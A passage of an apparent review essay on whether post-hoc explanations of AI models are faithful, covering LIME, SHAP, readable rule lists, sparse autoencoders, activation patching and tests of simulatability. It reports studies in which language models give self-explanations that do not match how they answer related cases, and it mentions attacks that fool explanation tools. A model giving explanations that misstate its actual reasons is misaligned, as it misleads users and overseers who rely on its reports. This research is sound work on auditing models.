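|---|---|---|
| Map: the explanation gives the same output as the model for every input | Fails, with 95% agreement | Passes, for someone who has the list |
| Elimination: the decision stays the same without the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant | Fails, because the decision depends on the postcode | Passes, because income makes no difference |
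| Probability: one of the other rules holds more often than a chosen threshold | Passes the map rule at a threshold of 90% | Passes |

The probability rule does not exclude the false explanation. Sullivan thinks this rule may be good enough for engineers looking for faults, but not for people who want the actual reason for a decision.

Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP are at considerable risk of failing by these standards. In one comparison of explanation methods, the best reached only about 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often scored lower. Other researchers have hidden a model's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests elimination, but the sufficiency tests used on text come close. They remove all the low-scoring words at once and check whether the output stays the same. These tests share the weaknesses of other deletion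 tests.

Explanations that tell people what to change can also fail by hiding the main cause of a decision. Suppose a lender's model heavily penalises women, and the lender tells a rejected woman that paying off her debts would get her the loan. The advice may be sound, but it does not tell her that her sex was the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan would allow it as a recommendation, provided the applicant knows that it does not explain why she was refused.

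One remedy Sullivan suggests is to use several explanation methods together, as chemists use two models of chemical bonds that make incompatible assumptions. An attack that researchers designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, which gives this idea some support. But it would require a rule for combining explanations that conflict, and Sullivan warns that several explanations at once can confuse people. She therefore expects the approach to work better for engineers auditing a model than for the public.

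### A gas law and a loan explanation

Sullivan's elimination rule raises a practical question about who checks that the omitted parts are unimportant. For gases, physicists have done it. They can write the exact relationship as the ideal law plus a series of corrections,

PV / nRT = 1 + B/v + C/v² + …

where v is the volume per unit amount of gas, and B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. B reflects the forces between pairs of molecules and C those among three at a time. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, the first correction is about half a percent at normal atmospheric pressure and about 10% at twenty times that pressure. An engineer can therefore work out whether the ideal law is good enough for a particular tank.

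A comparable LIME explanation would approximate the lender's model, which predicts a default risk of 30% for applicants with neither a low income nor a short credit history, and 80% for those with both. LIME gives more weight to cases closer to the applicant's, but this example weights them equally to keep the arithmetic simple. The best-fitting linear model then starts at 25% and adds 30 points for low income and 20 for a short history, leaving out the interaction between the two factors. Whether the omission matters depends on where the lender sets the cut-off.

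| Factors present | Lender's model | Linear explanation | Decisions if the lender refuses above 60% | Decisions if the lender refuses above 52% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30% | 25% | Both approve | Both approve |
| Low income only | 50% | 55% | Both approve | Model approves, explanation refuses |
| Short history only | 40% | 45% | Both approve | Both approve |
| Both | 80% | 75% | Both refuse | Both refuse |

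With a cut-off of 60%, the missing interaction changes no decision, so the linear explanation is a successful idealization of who gets a loan. With a cut-off of 52%, the explanation would mislead an applicant with both factors who was thinking of building a longer credit history, because it implies that this would not be enough to get the loan, when in fact it would. The applicant would see the same two numbers, 30 and 20, in either case.

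The lender could discover the problem by running its model on four cases. An explanation of a model is easier to check in this way than a scientific model is, since biologists cannot rerun the evolution of bats. Fleisher's critics tend to overlook this advantage. But only people with access to the model can run such a check, and the applicant has no access. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that one can measure how badly LIME's linear model fits, so a lender could at least print that figure in its letters.

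Two other differences weaken the comparison with the gas law. Scientists have tested the same law in many conditions since 1834, whereas LIME produces a new simplification for every prediction, so its success in explaining earlier predictions is only indirect evidence that it will explain the next one correctly. As Sullivan points out, scientific idealizations usually set aside particular details to reach something general, while local explanations set aside the model's general behaviour to describe a particular case.

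The other difference is in what readers know. Physics students know that molecules affect each other, so they do not mistake the gas law's assumption of no interaction for a fact. Sullivan attributes much of the law's success to users who know enough physics to recognise where it simplifies. A borrower who sees a LIME explanation that does not mention employment cannot tell whether the model ignored employment, employment had a small effect, or LIME dropped it to stay within its limit on the number of features.

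Fleisher's comparison therefore defends an explanation only if someone has checked its omissions against the use that people will make of it.

### Usefulness in medicine

Doctors may care less about how a model works than about whether an explanation helps them treat patients. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that post-hoc explanations are valuable even though they only approximate a model's reasoning. They cite a study in which adding heatmaps to an AI system's predictions made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions on chest X-rays. Experts who saw heatmaps were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

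This is a good reason to show radiologists heatmaps, but weak evidence that they understood the model. A heatmap may help simply by drawing attention to a shadow on the lung, which the radiologist then judges as they would any other shadow.

Hatherley and colleagues have better evidence in another study, where explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. They call what these people gained functional understanding, which means knowing what a system will do without necessarily knowing how it does it. A doctor with this ability can judge how much weight to give the system's advice. The study demonstrated only a limited kind of understanding, but this directly contradicts the claim that users gain only an illusion of understanding.

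Their third argument is that explanations can help doctors justify their own decisions. For example, a doctor who has examined the shadow on the X-ray can cite it as a reason to order a biopsy. Because this justification depends on the shadow, it would still hold if the heatmap turned out to be unfaithful. If the doctor can only point to the heatmap, the justification is no better than the evidence that the heatmap is reliable. Hatherley and colleagues recommend giving doctors such evidence, including how well the system performs, what data its developers used and which unusual cases it handles badly.

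Hatherley and colleagues do not claim that explanations always help. In some studies, explanations led people to rely too heavily on a system or made the human and machine less accurate as a team. Hatherley and colleagues suggest asking doctors for their own judgement before they see the system's advice, or making them wait 30 seconds for it. They call post-hoc explanation a useful tool but not a "silver bullet". Lipton could agree with nearly all of this, since he thought a diagnosis model might inform doctors without showing how it worked. They disagree with the stronger critics, who say that an explanation has no value if it fails to replicate the model.

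### From the model to the world

Scientists often want an explanation to teach them about nature as well as about a model. In his 2024 defence of post-hoc methods, Oh argued that explanations can do this through what he called mediated understanding. A researcher explains a model that predicts a disease, forms a hypothesis about the biology from the features the model relies on, and tests the hypothesis against other evidence. The researcher also uses existing knowledge of the disease to choose the explanation method. Oh also proposed a standard of "bounded factivity", which requires an explanation to be true only within limits that the researcher states openly.

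In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) set out how little the explanation contributes without the outside evidence. They describe a chain with two links, in which the model approximates something in the world and the explanation approximates the model. Scientists test the first link by comparing the model's predictions with what happens, and the second by measuring faithfulness. Neither test shows whether the model reaches its predictions the way nature produces the outcome. According to Oh and Jin, this gap would remain even if the model predicted perfectly and the explanation were perfectly faithful.

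Suppose a model predicts exactly who will default on a loan using only postcodes, and "postcode" is a faithful explanation of its outputs. It does not follow that living in a particular place makes people default. A factory may have closed nearby and put many residents out of work. Someone who lost their job there and then moved away would get a lower predicted risk, but would be just as short of money.

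Oh and Jin conclude that the chain can suggest how something might work but cannot establish how it actually works. Even the suggestion requires outside support, such as established theory, similar systems that are already understood, or a feasible experiment. Without such support, scientists cannot distinguish a feature that matters in nature from one that happened to be useful in the training data. The argument is persuasive and compatible with Oh's earlier position, which also called for empirical testing. It gives less support to researchers who publish a list of SHAP scores as a discovery about a disease.

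The limit affects borrowers who want to know how to become less likely to default, but not those who only want to know why the lender's model refused them, because they are asking about the model itself. Sullivan likewise separates questions about the model from questions about the world, and warns that advice on reversing a decision often requires answers to both. For example, a model may treat income and working hours as separate inputs, although few people can raise one without changing the other.

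### Justifying reasons

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and the ethicist Julian Savulescu (2026) propose that institutions stop trying to explain black boxes and justify their decisions instead. They start by distinguishing motivating reasons, which lead someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anyone. Models have no motives in the ordinary sense, but the 2023 article treated the features that cause an output as the nearest equivalent.

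In Babic and colleagues' main example, a patient called Tom learns that an algorithm has placed him low in the queue for a kidney. They argue that LIME or SHAP would fail to give him the algorithm's motivating reason, which is what these tools are supposed to provide. A justification would address whether his place is fair. It might compare his need, his chance of surviving the operation and the years of life he could gain with those of other patients. It might also show that race and religion played no role. Babic and colleagues would have people write it, because they doubt that software should settle moral questions.

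They support the proposal by pointing out that people already trust things they do not understand. Nobody fully knows how paracetamol relieves pain, but doctors prescribe it because they trust the trials and the regulators behind it. Similarly, an appeal judge reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and does not usually ask what really motivated the decision.

This is close to a view that Babic and Cohen had rejected three years earlier. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield had suggested that a bank could give a refused applicant any legitimate reason that fitted the data, such as a low credit score, even if it was not the actual reason. Babic and Cohen replied with an example in which one pilot follows another. If the leader slows down because of thick cloud but says the gap between them had grown too large, the second pilot will not know to slow down the next time they meet cloud, and they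 may crash. Both reasons would have justified slowing down, but only the real one helps the second pilot predict what the leader will do.

They also explained why the comparison with appeal judges fails for machines. Courts accept not knowing a judge's real motives because judges may not know them either, whereas developers can sometimes build a model whose reasons are visible. The 2026 article still recommends such models where they perform well enough, and offers justification mainly for cases where they do not. The article also avoids the charge of insincerity, since an institution that openly offers a justification does not pretend to report the cause. But a justification would still not help the second pilot predict what the leader will do.

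Lipton asked whether an explanation reports what drove a model's output. Babic and colleagues instead ask whether the decision is acceptable, so their proposal does not answer him. Their question matters in its own right, because an accurate explanation of a racist decision would not make the decision any better. They are also right that people who demand an explanation sometimes want a justification, as when a parent asks a child to explain a broken window.

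However, the two questions are hard to separate. Babic and colleagues imagine a kidney queue in which 50 older white patients in poor health all come before 50 younger Black patients in good health. They find this outcome hard to justify but allow that someone might defend it if coin flips had set the order. If so, whether the outcome is acceptable depends partly on how it was produced, and nobody knows how a black box produced its outcome.

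The postcode lender could also exploit the difference. Of the 500 people it refuses, 475 have low incomes, which is a legitimate ground for refusing a loan. The lender could send those 475 people letters giving that justification, and each letter would look reasonable on its own. Comparing all 1,000 applications would show that the lender had approved 25 people with low incomes and refused 25 with higher incomes. Babic and colleagues recommend examining outcomes across whole groups, so their approach could expose the pattern. But an applicant would still need the actual reason to know whether a better-paid job would help.

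## Whether simple models or inspection of internals avoid the problem

An applicant who could read the lender's model would see the list of flagged postcodes without having to trust a letter. Rudin argues that post-hoc explanations necessarily differ from the models they describe, and wants developers to build readable models whenever the stakes are high. Other researchers keep the opaque model and study the calculations inside it. They all want an account that comes from the model itself rather than from a second model fitted to its outputs.

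### Models that people can read

One of Rudin's examples predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years. An algorithm called CORELS learned the model from records in Broward County, Florida, and all of it fits in four lines:

1. Predict an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
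3. Otherwise, predict an arrest if the defendant has more than three earlier offences.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest value of

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error. Trying every possible list would take far too long, but the algorithm uses mathematical results to rule out most of them, and it found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

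When the model is a rule list, the explanation of a prediction is the rule that produced it, so the explanation cannot misrepresent the model. The list also shows what would change the prediction. For example, it predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a 19-year-old woman with no record, so a defence lawyer can see that sex made the difference and object.

COMPAS, the commercial system that American courts use, has more than 130 inputs but was no more accurate on the Florida data. Long forms also make mistakes more likely. If staff enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

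Rudin thinks that simple models are seldom less accurate than complex ones when the data are a table whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offences. When her team predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped more, because it led the team to faults in the data. That is one researcher's experience, though she also cites studies in which readable and standard models predicted rearrest about equally well. The comparison with COMPAS is limited evidence about complexity. By Rudin's account, COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and people could probably understand it if the company published it. The comparison shows that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate, but a complex model could still be more accurate in other cases.

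Readable models take more work to build because they require harder computations and knowledge of the subject. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least requiring organisations to report how accurate readable models are.

Lipton's doubts about the transparency of linear models extend to rule sets and decision trees. A person may be able to follow the dozen questions that led to one decision in a big tree but not take in the whole tree. Inputs can be obscure too. Knowing the weight of an elaborate statistic calculated from six hours of heart-rate readings does not tell a nurse much. These doubts have little force against a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences, but more against a bank's claim that a model is interpretable because it is linear.

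A readable model can also mislead people about the world. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Someone could read this model correctly and still draw the false and dangerous conclusion that asthma itself lowers the risk.

### What people do with a readable model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, on whether seeing inside a model helps people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some used a two-feature model, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others used an eight-feature model. Within each group, some saw the model's weights and others saw only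 its prediction. The two models gave the same predictions for all but one of the apartments, so the groups differed almost only in what they were shown.

In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. People who saw the weights of a two-feature model guessed best, so reading a small model gave them an understanding they could demonstrate. People who saw all the weights of an eight-feature model guessed worst, behind even those who saw no weights. Lipton's worry about model size therefore applies to laypeople at eight features as well as at thousands.

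The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because its price rose with every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. The researchers suggest that the numbers distracted them from the odd layout, and that people without the weights wrongly assumed the model would account for the layout, guessed a lower price, and then stayed near that guess. If so, some people without the weights did better because they misunderstood the model.

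The disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where participants priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. It came back in the fourth, but a message pointing out the unusual layout largely removed it.

The weight that caused the mistake was on the screen throughout, and the researchers had used it to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. A visible model helps people who look for its faults, and a bank's auditor has more reason to look than someone paid $2.50 for an online task.

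### Language models built for readability

A model that consists of three rules is too simple to generate a paragraph of text. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs tried to make Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters, readable by changing how they trained it. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). They also added a layer just before the output, where each concept has its own direction (a particular pattern of activity). The score for each possible next word is a sum of contributions from this layer, so a user can see exactly how much each concept added to the score and can turn a concept up or down.

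Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller trial models, the concepts matched their labels better as the models grew. This is good evidence that readability need not become harder to achieve in larger models.

The sum shows what each concept contributed but not what activated it. The concepts are activated by a transformer, the usual kind of network in language models, which is as hard to interpret as any other transformer. Suppose a lender used such a model, and the word "refuse" had a score of 5, with 4 points coming from a concept labelled "low income". The arithmetic would be right, but if the transformer activated that concept whenever the application included a flagged postcode, a better-paid job would not help the applicant.

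In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen and colleagues made a similar objection to many models that developers call interpretable by design. Some of these models answer a question through a chain of steps with readable names, such as "find", "filter" and "take the largest number". But each step is itself a neural network, with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

### Labels on the parts of a network

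Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal computation of networks that were not designed to be readable. They look for units, or combinations of units, that become active when the input has some property, and then for a circuit, a set of connections through which those units produce the output. If they succeed, their account matches the network's internal computation, a match that tests on inputs and outputs alone cannot establish.

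The units have no labels, however, so a researcher, or often another language model, looks at the inputs that activate a unit most and describes what they have in common. That description is also a post-hoc explanation, and it can be plausible but wrong.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a clear case in BERT, an early language model. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events with dates, and in novels, they described people taking things from a pocket or briefcase. Any one collection alone would have suggested a neat label for the unit that the other two contradicted.

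The researchers then had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences.

| How the researchers chose the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Those that most activated one unit | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Those furthest along a random combination of units | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| At random | 4 of 29 (14%) |

Finding a pattern was therefore no evidence that a unit had a special role. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the pattern changes from one collection to the next.

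Some directions were consistent across different collections of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs in any single collection, and for 1.9% in all four collections. Testing a label on several kinds of text removes many false labels.

### Readable features in random networks

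Because one unit often responds to unrelated things, researchers now commonly train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break a layer's activations into simpler features. It approximates the activations x as

x ≈ Σ zⱼdⱼ

where each dⱼ is a feature's direction, each zⱼ is how active that feature is, and nearly all the zⱼ are zero. There may be tens of thousands of features, so a language model writes the labels. To score a label, a language model uses it to predict where in a text the feature is active.

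In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this procedure to language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. As in the randomization checks on heatmaps, an explanation of what a model has learned should differ when the model has learned nothing. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels for the randomized models scored about as well as those for trained models.

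The labels for the random networks were not necessarily false. A random network still preserves some of the structure of its input, so a feature may really respond to one particular word. Features in later layers became less tied to single words in the trained models but stayed simple in the random ones. The score measures whether a label predicts when a feature is active, so a high score does not show that the model has learned a concept.

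In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. Labels for the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of precise edits to the model's behaviour, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The researchers also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, all four kinds of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

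The features of a fully trained autoencoder may still be meaningful. Part of every autoencoder was still trained, and in one version the directions could turn by up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. But a high score on these tests, one of which was an intervention, is weak evidence that the model really uses a feature.

### Interventions on the inside of a network

Defenders of mechanistic research can reply that a well-chosen intervention may disprove a proposed mechanism. The usual method is activation patching. A researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activation of one part, and then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved activation in place. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that part seems to carry the location. If the answer stays the same, the result is evidence against the proposed mechanism.

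Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can succeed for the wrong reason. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output. An input of x gives the units the values x, 0 and x, and the output is

0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit).

The third unit alone produces the output, since the first has no effect on it and the second is always zero. Suppose a researcher takes the activations for an input of 5 and patches them into a run on an input of 1, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally.

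| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 1 with the patch | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The first unit differs by 4 between the two runs, and the patch spreads that difference over both units. This activates the second unit, which is inactive in normal use, and the output changes to 5, as if these two units carried the input.

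Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. In a typical task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier proposed that parts of layers 7 and 8 send a signal about the position of the repeated name, which parts of layers 9 to 11 use to choose the other name. Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that carried this signal in each of two places, then removed the part of each direction that could not affect later calculations.

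| Where the direction was | Fall in preference for the right name | Same, without the disconnected part | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A processing block in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| The main channel between layers, after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |

A fall of more than 100% means that, on average, the model scored the wrong name above the right one. The direction in the processing block lost most of its effect, and patching the whole block made the model slightly more likely to give the right answer. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the patch had created a pathway the model does not normally use.

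Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended the search method, which some of them had helped to develop. They ran the removal test on the third unit of the three-unit network, which alone carries the input to the output. That unit also has a disconnected part, because raising it by 2 while lowering the second unit by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, a patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the right answer. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in such a small network the roles of the units depend on how one describes them. They argue that in a real model, a similar redescription would have to mix separate components.

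Wu and colleagues also object that nothing has been found if a patch switches only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues reply that several parts often perform the same function together, so one part can matter even if it does not switch the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues' reply shows that the removal test alone cannot settle such cases. But the two sides' preferred measures agree about GPT-2, where the direction in the main channel does far better on both.

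That direction is also a good example of a mechanism passing a test it could have failed. If Wang and colleagues were right, the signal had to pass through the main channel after layer 8. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction there would most shift the later layers' attention from one name to the other, without tuning it to change the model's answers. Patching along it lowered the model's preference for the right name by 111.5%, or 106.5% without the disconnected part. A rival proposal that the processing block carried the signal did badly in the same experiments.

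### Several mechanisms for one network

Refuting one mechanism may leave more than one other possible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the mechanisms that remained possible in a network small enough to search thoroughly. It had two hidden layers of three units, and its output was 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. It could also check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first.

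The researchers found 85 sub-networks that each did the whole job perfectly on its own. On average, 535.8 different sets of logical steps fitted each sub-network's units, for a total of 45,543 accounts. The researchers then took two candidate procedures and searched for places where the network might carry out each one. They found 159 matches that passed every intervention, including some for both procedures.

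The first count overstates the problem, because a sub-network that *can* do the job alone may not be the one that does it in the full network. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss, because the researchers tested them by intervening on the full network. Tiny networks trained on one easy task may also have unusual amounts of spare capacity. The number of accounts fell when the researchers trained networks on up to four tasks at once, but it rose steeply when they made the networks larger. Nobody can do an exhaustive count for a large language model.

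Méloux and colleagues write that having several accounts may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network, since any account that passes the tests will do. It matters more to someone who wants to know which procedure the network really follows. Choosing the simplest account did not settle that question in their experiments, so they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an account to cover every part of the network or to justify leaving a part out.

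### What is left of the six steps

If a model is small enough to read, its rule is the explanation, however strange it sounds. Step 2 of the argument against post-hoc explanations, that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, therefore no longer applies. Neither does step 4, that methods tend to yield plausible explanations whether or not they are faithful. Step 1, that people cannot check an explanation, no longer holds for anyone who can get the model, although the apartment experiments suggest that many people will not look closely.

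Developers can still select for acceptance (step 3), but in a less harmful way. Sex is an optional input to CORELS, so a developer who expected complaints about the rule for young men could leave sex out. That would change the predictions as well as what defendants hear about them.

Steps 5 and 6, about the sense of understanding, are somewhat weaker for simple models, because people who could see a model's two weights really were better at predicting its output. But someone who understands a model may still miss its errors, or mistake a fact about the model for a fact about asthma.

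Studying internals weakens step 1 for researchers, who can test an account by intervening on the model. Step 2 still holds, because a plausible label can be wrong and several mechanisms can pass the same tests. Step 3 can also apply again if researchers select features by how well their labels score. Step 6 has further support from a study of BERT, in which annotators saw patterns in random directions as often as in real units.

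A refused applicant cannot test the lender's network by changing its internal activations, so if the lender's letter included a label for something inside the network, they could not check it themselves. They would have more reason to believe the label than the lender's usual explanation only if someone independent had tried to refute it.

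## Tests that tell warranted from unwarranted understanding

To refute an explanation, an independent tester needs a test that would turn out differently if the explanation were false. Asking people whether they understand doesn't meet this requirement, since more than a third of Baer's participants said they did after seeing heatmaps from which they learned almost nothing. Researchers have instead asked people to predict a model's outputs, to change them, or to find a fault planted in the model. People can pass all of these tests without understanding the model, so the results depend heavily on which shortcuts the researchers prevented.

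### Predicting a model's outputs

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two tests that many researchers have since adapted. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and works out how to change the input to get a different output. Later researchers usually change the input themselves and ask the person to predict the new output.

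Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, noticed that forward simulation in its original form was often trivial, because LIME's explanation can include the model's predicted probability, which the person only has to read off. They therefore explained some cases and tested people on others. They also measured how well people predicted before seeing any explanations, and chose test cases so that the model was wrong in half of them. Otherwise, someone who knew the right answers could predict a good model's outputs without having learned anything about it.

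Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. LIME improved the students' predictions of the census model's output by 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71%. A method that displays a similar training case improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. No other method had a clear effect. They made 20 such comparisons, and chance would make about one in 20 look significant, so the two improvements are not certain.

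The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Their ratings did not predict whether they would get the next question right. Explanations that combined several methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

One failure shows how a true explanation can be useless for prediction. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and one method explained this with a rule about the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary" and changed two others. The rule only covered reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help the students predict that the model would rate the altered review as negative.

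### Explanations that give away the answer

Testing people on different cases from the ones explained to them prevents the simplest kind of leak, where the explanation gives away the output. If a lender's letter begins "We refused your application because", anyone who reads it can predict the refusal, whatever reason comes next. Leaks are harder to avoid when researchers test whether a written explanation supports the output it accompanies.

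Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, trained models to answer questions and explain their answers, and used another model, the simulator, to predict the answers. They counted an explanation as leaking if the simulator could predict the answer from the explanation alone. For example, one model answered that marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to "exhaustion", and explained that if you run too hard "you are likely to be exhausted". About 85% of the human-written explanations for one set of questions leaked, and 97% for another. The researchers did not count leaking as a fault, because good reasons naturally make their conclusion easier to predict.

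Instead they calculated how much explanations improved the simulator's accuracy, separately for those that leaked and those that did not, and averaged the two figures. With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| | Explanations | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 (70%) | 80 (100%) | +30 points |
| Not leaking | 20 | 14 (70%) | 12 (60%) | −10 points |
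| All | 100 | 70% | 92% | +22 points |

The adjusted score is (30 − 10) / 2 = 10 points, less than half the unadjusted gain. In the actual experiment, explanations from one model let the simulator predict 92% of answers to common-sense questions, but their adjusted score was −1.3. Human-written explanations gave slightly lower accuracy, 90%, but an adjusted score of 14.7. Ranking by accuracy alone would wrongly place the model's explanations above the human-written ones.

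The adjustment reduces the effect of leaks but does not remove it. In the invented example, the explanations that did not leak did harm, but the score is still positive because the leaking ones count for half. Ratings did not help to identify the good explanations either. Crowd workers rated leaking explanations slightly higher, and leakage predicted their ratings better than anything else the researchers measured.

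### Predicting a language model from what it says

A self-explanation can also help people predict a model's answers to other questions. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can, people will expect it to answer that penguins can fly. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, generated such follow-up questions for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked people which answers the explanations implied. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because pork is uncommon in Muslim countries. When asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered no.

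On yes-or-no questions, the models gave the answer their explanations implied about 80% of the time. To check that their measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model defend answers it had rejected, and the figure fell from 83% to 38%. They also found that plausible explanations were no better than others for predicting the models' answers. This fits the "independent" row of the earlier table on selection, in which choosing explanations for their appeal leaves accuracy unchanged. However, they did not measure how often people would have predicted correctly without an explanation, so some of the 80% may have been easy to guess.

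Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that baseline. They gave 18 language models 7,000 pairs of similar cases, for instance two patients who differed in at most two facts. Five other models then predicted the answer to the second case from the answer to the first, with and without the self-explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

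gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of the 30 possible points, or 33%. The 18 models, which included members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, had gains between 11% and 37%. Unlike tests with planted cues, this test can still measure differences between models that are too capable for a cue to sway.

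Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Random variation in the models' answers explains some of the failures, as Herrewijnen and colleagues would expect, but not most of them. For one model, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have had a gain of 78%, compared with 36% from the model's explanations.

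Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. The difference was small but consistent across all five families, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

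Between 88% and 95% of the gain therefore remained after the swap. Much of what the predictors learned may have been how any sensible model would treat a patient with chest pain. But models that give the same answer may also share reasons for it, so the borrowed explanation could be partly true of both. In that case, the difference between the two gains is a cautious estimate of how much a self-explanation reveals about its own model.

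Mayne's predictors were language models, and people may learn less from explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Everyone saw the explanations second, so some of the added confidence may come from seeing the question again.

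The type of follow-up question affected volunteers' scores far more than the explanation did. Volunteers given explanations got 84% right when the follow-up changed a word such as "all" to "some", and 40% right when it reversed an assumption in the original question. A tester could therefore make people seem to understand a model well by asking easy follow-ups.

### Teaching a student model

A person can also use an explanation to learn about a model's other decisions. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, built a test on this idea, with Lipton as a co-author. They compare it to someone who studies past university admissions to predict future ones. Real reasons for each decision should help, but "We received far too many applications" should not. In their test, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model from examples of the teacher's outputs. Some students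 also get explanations while they learn, but none get them in the test. The value of the explanations is

accuracy of students taught with explanations − accuracy of students taught without

where accuracy means agreement with the teacher on new inputs.

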